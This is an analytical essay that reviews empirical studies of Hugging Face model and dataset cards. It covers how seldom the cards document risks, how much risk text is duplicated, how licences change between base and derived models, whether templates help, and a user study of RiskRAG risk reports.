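In July 2024, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected the cards of 461,181 models for *RiskRAG* (2025). They found sections on risks, limitations or similar topics in 64,116 cards (14%), and 96% of these sections were exact duplicates of another card's. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 distinct texts, equivalent to 0.6% of all cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a compressed version of a model shares most of the original's faults. Unchanged template text would also count as a duplicate.

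Several other studies offer a rough picture of the trend:

| Study | Models | Share with a card | Share that cover risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% | 17.4% of cards |
| Rao and colleagues, July 2024 | 765,973 | 60% | 14% of cards |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 1.86 million | 67% | Not counted |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Not counted | 16.7% of models |

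The studies' methods differ too much to show whether the rate in the last column rose or fell, but none suggests a large improvement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool that turns a repository's contents into a standard inventory. The tool found a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% of the models and a licence for 73%. It probably misses a lot, since it recognised a meaningful description in only 211 cases, even though many popular models have long ones.

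Of the 100 cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined, more than 90% described the model's architecture and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. These rates are far higher than those in the larger studies, which suggests that the cards were not typical of the Hub.

Documentation for datasets has a similar problem. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found 7,433 cards for the 24,065 datasets on the Hub in March 2023. In those cards, 84% of section titles matched one of the 27 that the Hugging Face community suggests, so people do follow a template's headings. But readers can't tell much about a section's text from its title. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that dataset descriptions are usually complete, while advice on appropriate use gets very little attention.

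### What derived models inherit

Most people who upload a model have adapted someone else's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares the cards of adapted models with those of the base models they are linked to. On average, the adapted model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter and roughly half as long.

This average depends heavily on a few base models. A company's long card counts once for every model derived from the one it describes, possibly thousands of times. A short card may also be adequate if it links to a good one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that cards for derived models often extend the base model's card.

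A base model's documentation can be wrong for a model derived from it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on school maths problems made it give more harmful answers, so the original safety results would have misled anyone who relied on them. The derived model's card needs to report what changed, and only its developer can supply that information.

Laufer and colleagues say in their abstract that derived models' cards use templates and automatically generated text more often. Their evidence supports the claim about generated text better than the claim about templates, because they searched for the phrases "automatically generated" and "generated automatically" rather than for templates themselves. The phrases appeared in about 30% of derived models' cards. Trainer's hidden notice contains one of them, and the standard card for uploaded Transformers models contains the other. They were common in the cards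 of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons to a model) but not in those of merged or compressed models, which also suggests that training software was the source.

The 30% figure could overstate or understate how much documentation is empty. It counts completed cards whose developers forgot to delete the notice, and it misses blank templates that contain neither phrase, such as the one with 38 placeholders.

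Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that they differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexual content, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. Developers who switched from it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such conditions.

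A deployer who reads only the child model's card may therefore miss a restriction that still applies, such as a clause against removing a guardrail. Laufer and colleagues think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness is another possible reason, since it is easy to pick a familiar licence from a menu. The study also can't show how many of the unchanged licences developers chose deliberately and how many Trainer had copied.

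Longpre and colleagues found that, measured by downloads, licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing those that allow any use, which looks like the opposite trend. Both findings can be true, because popular base models dominate the downloads, while Laufer and colleagues counted changes in the many models derived from them.

### Does the template raise the minimum?

Supporters of templates can argue that people forget to mention risks unless prompted. A programmer who has just trained a model is thinking about accuracy and might never consider out-of-scope uses without a heading for them. Researchers have also built tools that prompt developers more actively, including the one in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). According to Rao and colleagues, such work has improved the reporting of technical risks, but not of risks in particular uses.

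Critics can point to cards where software has filled in precise figures but the risk section contains a placeholder or someone else's text. Such a card still looks like documentation, and it could be worse than no card if a hurried reader assumes that somebody has assessed the model.

For risks, the evidence fits the critics' view better. About 7.5% of all models on the Hub had a section on risks or limitations in Liang and colleagues' data, and 8.4% did in Rao and colleagues', despite the large increase in cards. Nearly all the later sections were copies. But this doesn't prove that the template made documentation worse, because many of the people who left it blank would probably have written nothing without it. A fair test would give some developers the template and others an empty page, and none of these studies did that.

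Hugging Face could ask developers to choose "tested", "not tested" or "not applicable" for each major risk before they publish. That would follow the advice in *Adaptoring* to supply no default where a choice matters. "Not tested" is quick to select and more informative than a placeholder. However, some people would select any answer just to complete the form, and falsely marking a risk as "tested" would be worse than leaving the field blank.

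Pressure to complete model cards may also come from outside the Hub. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares the Hub's cards with the template in a September 2025 draft standard for documenting models and datasets. Buyers could require a model's documentation to meet such a standard, which would give companies a reason to complete their cards but would have little effect on hobbyists.

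### From the card to the deployer's decision

None of these studies tracked whether a card's content changed what deployers did, such as whether they rejected a model or added a filter. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry.

The participants compared ordinary model cards with reports from RiskRAG, the researchers' own system. RiskRAG uses a language model to draft a list of risks from the 2,672 distinct risk sections and from 649 real incidents involving AI. It links each risk to a specific use, suggests ways to reduce the risk and lists the most important risks first. With these reports, participants gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously. This supports using automatic text, provided it contains something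 specific about the model.

The experiment shows that better information can change a decision when people have been asked to read it, but many wouldn't read it at work. One developer who helped design the reports said that "few people will read through like a whole text section". The participants also had nothing at stake, while the pharmacy's engineer might have a deadline and a manager who has already chosen the model. Liang and colleagues found medical models whose cards warned against using them as a clinical diagnostic tool. Download counts don't show whether a deployer read that warning and added safeguards or never opened the card.
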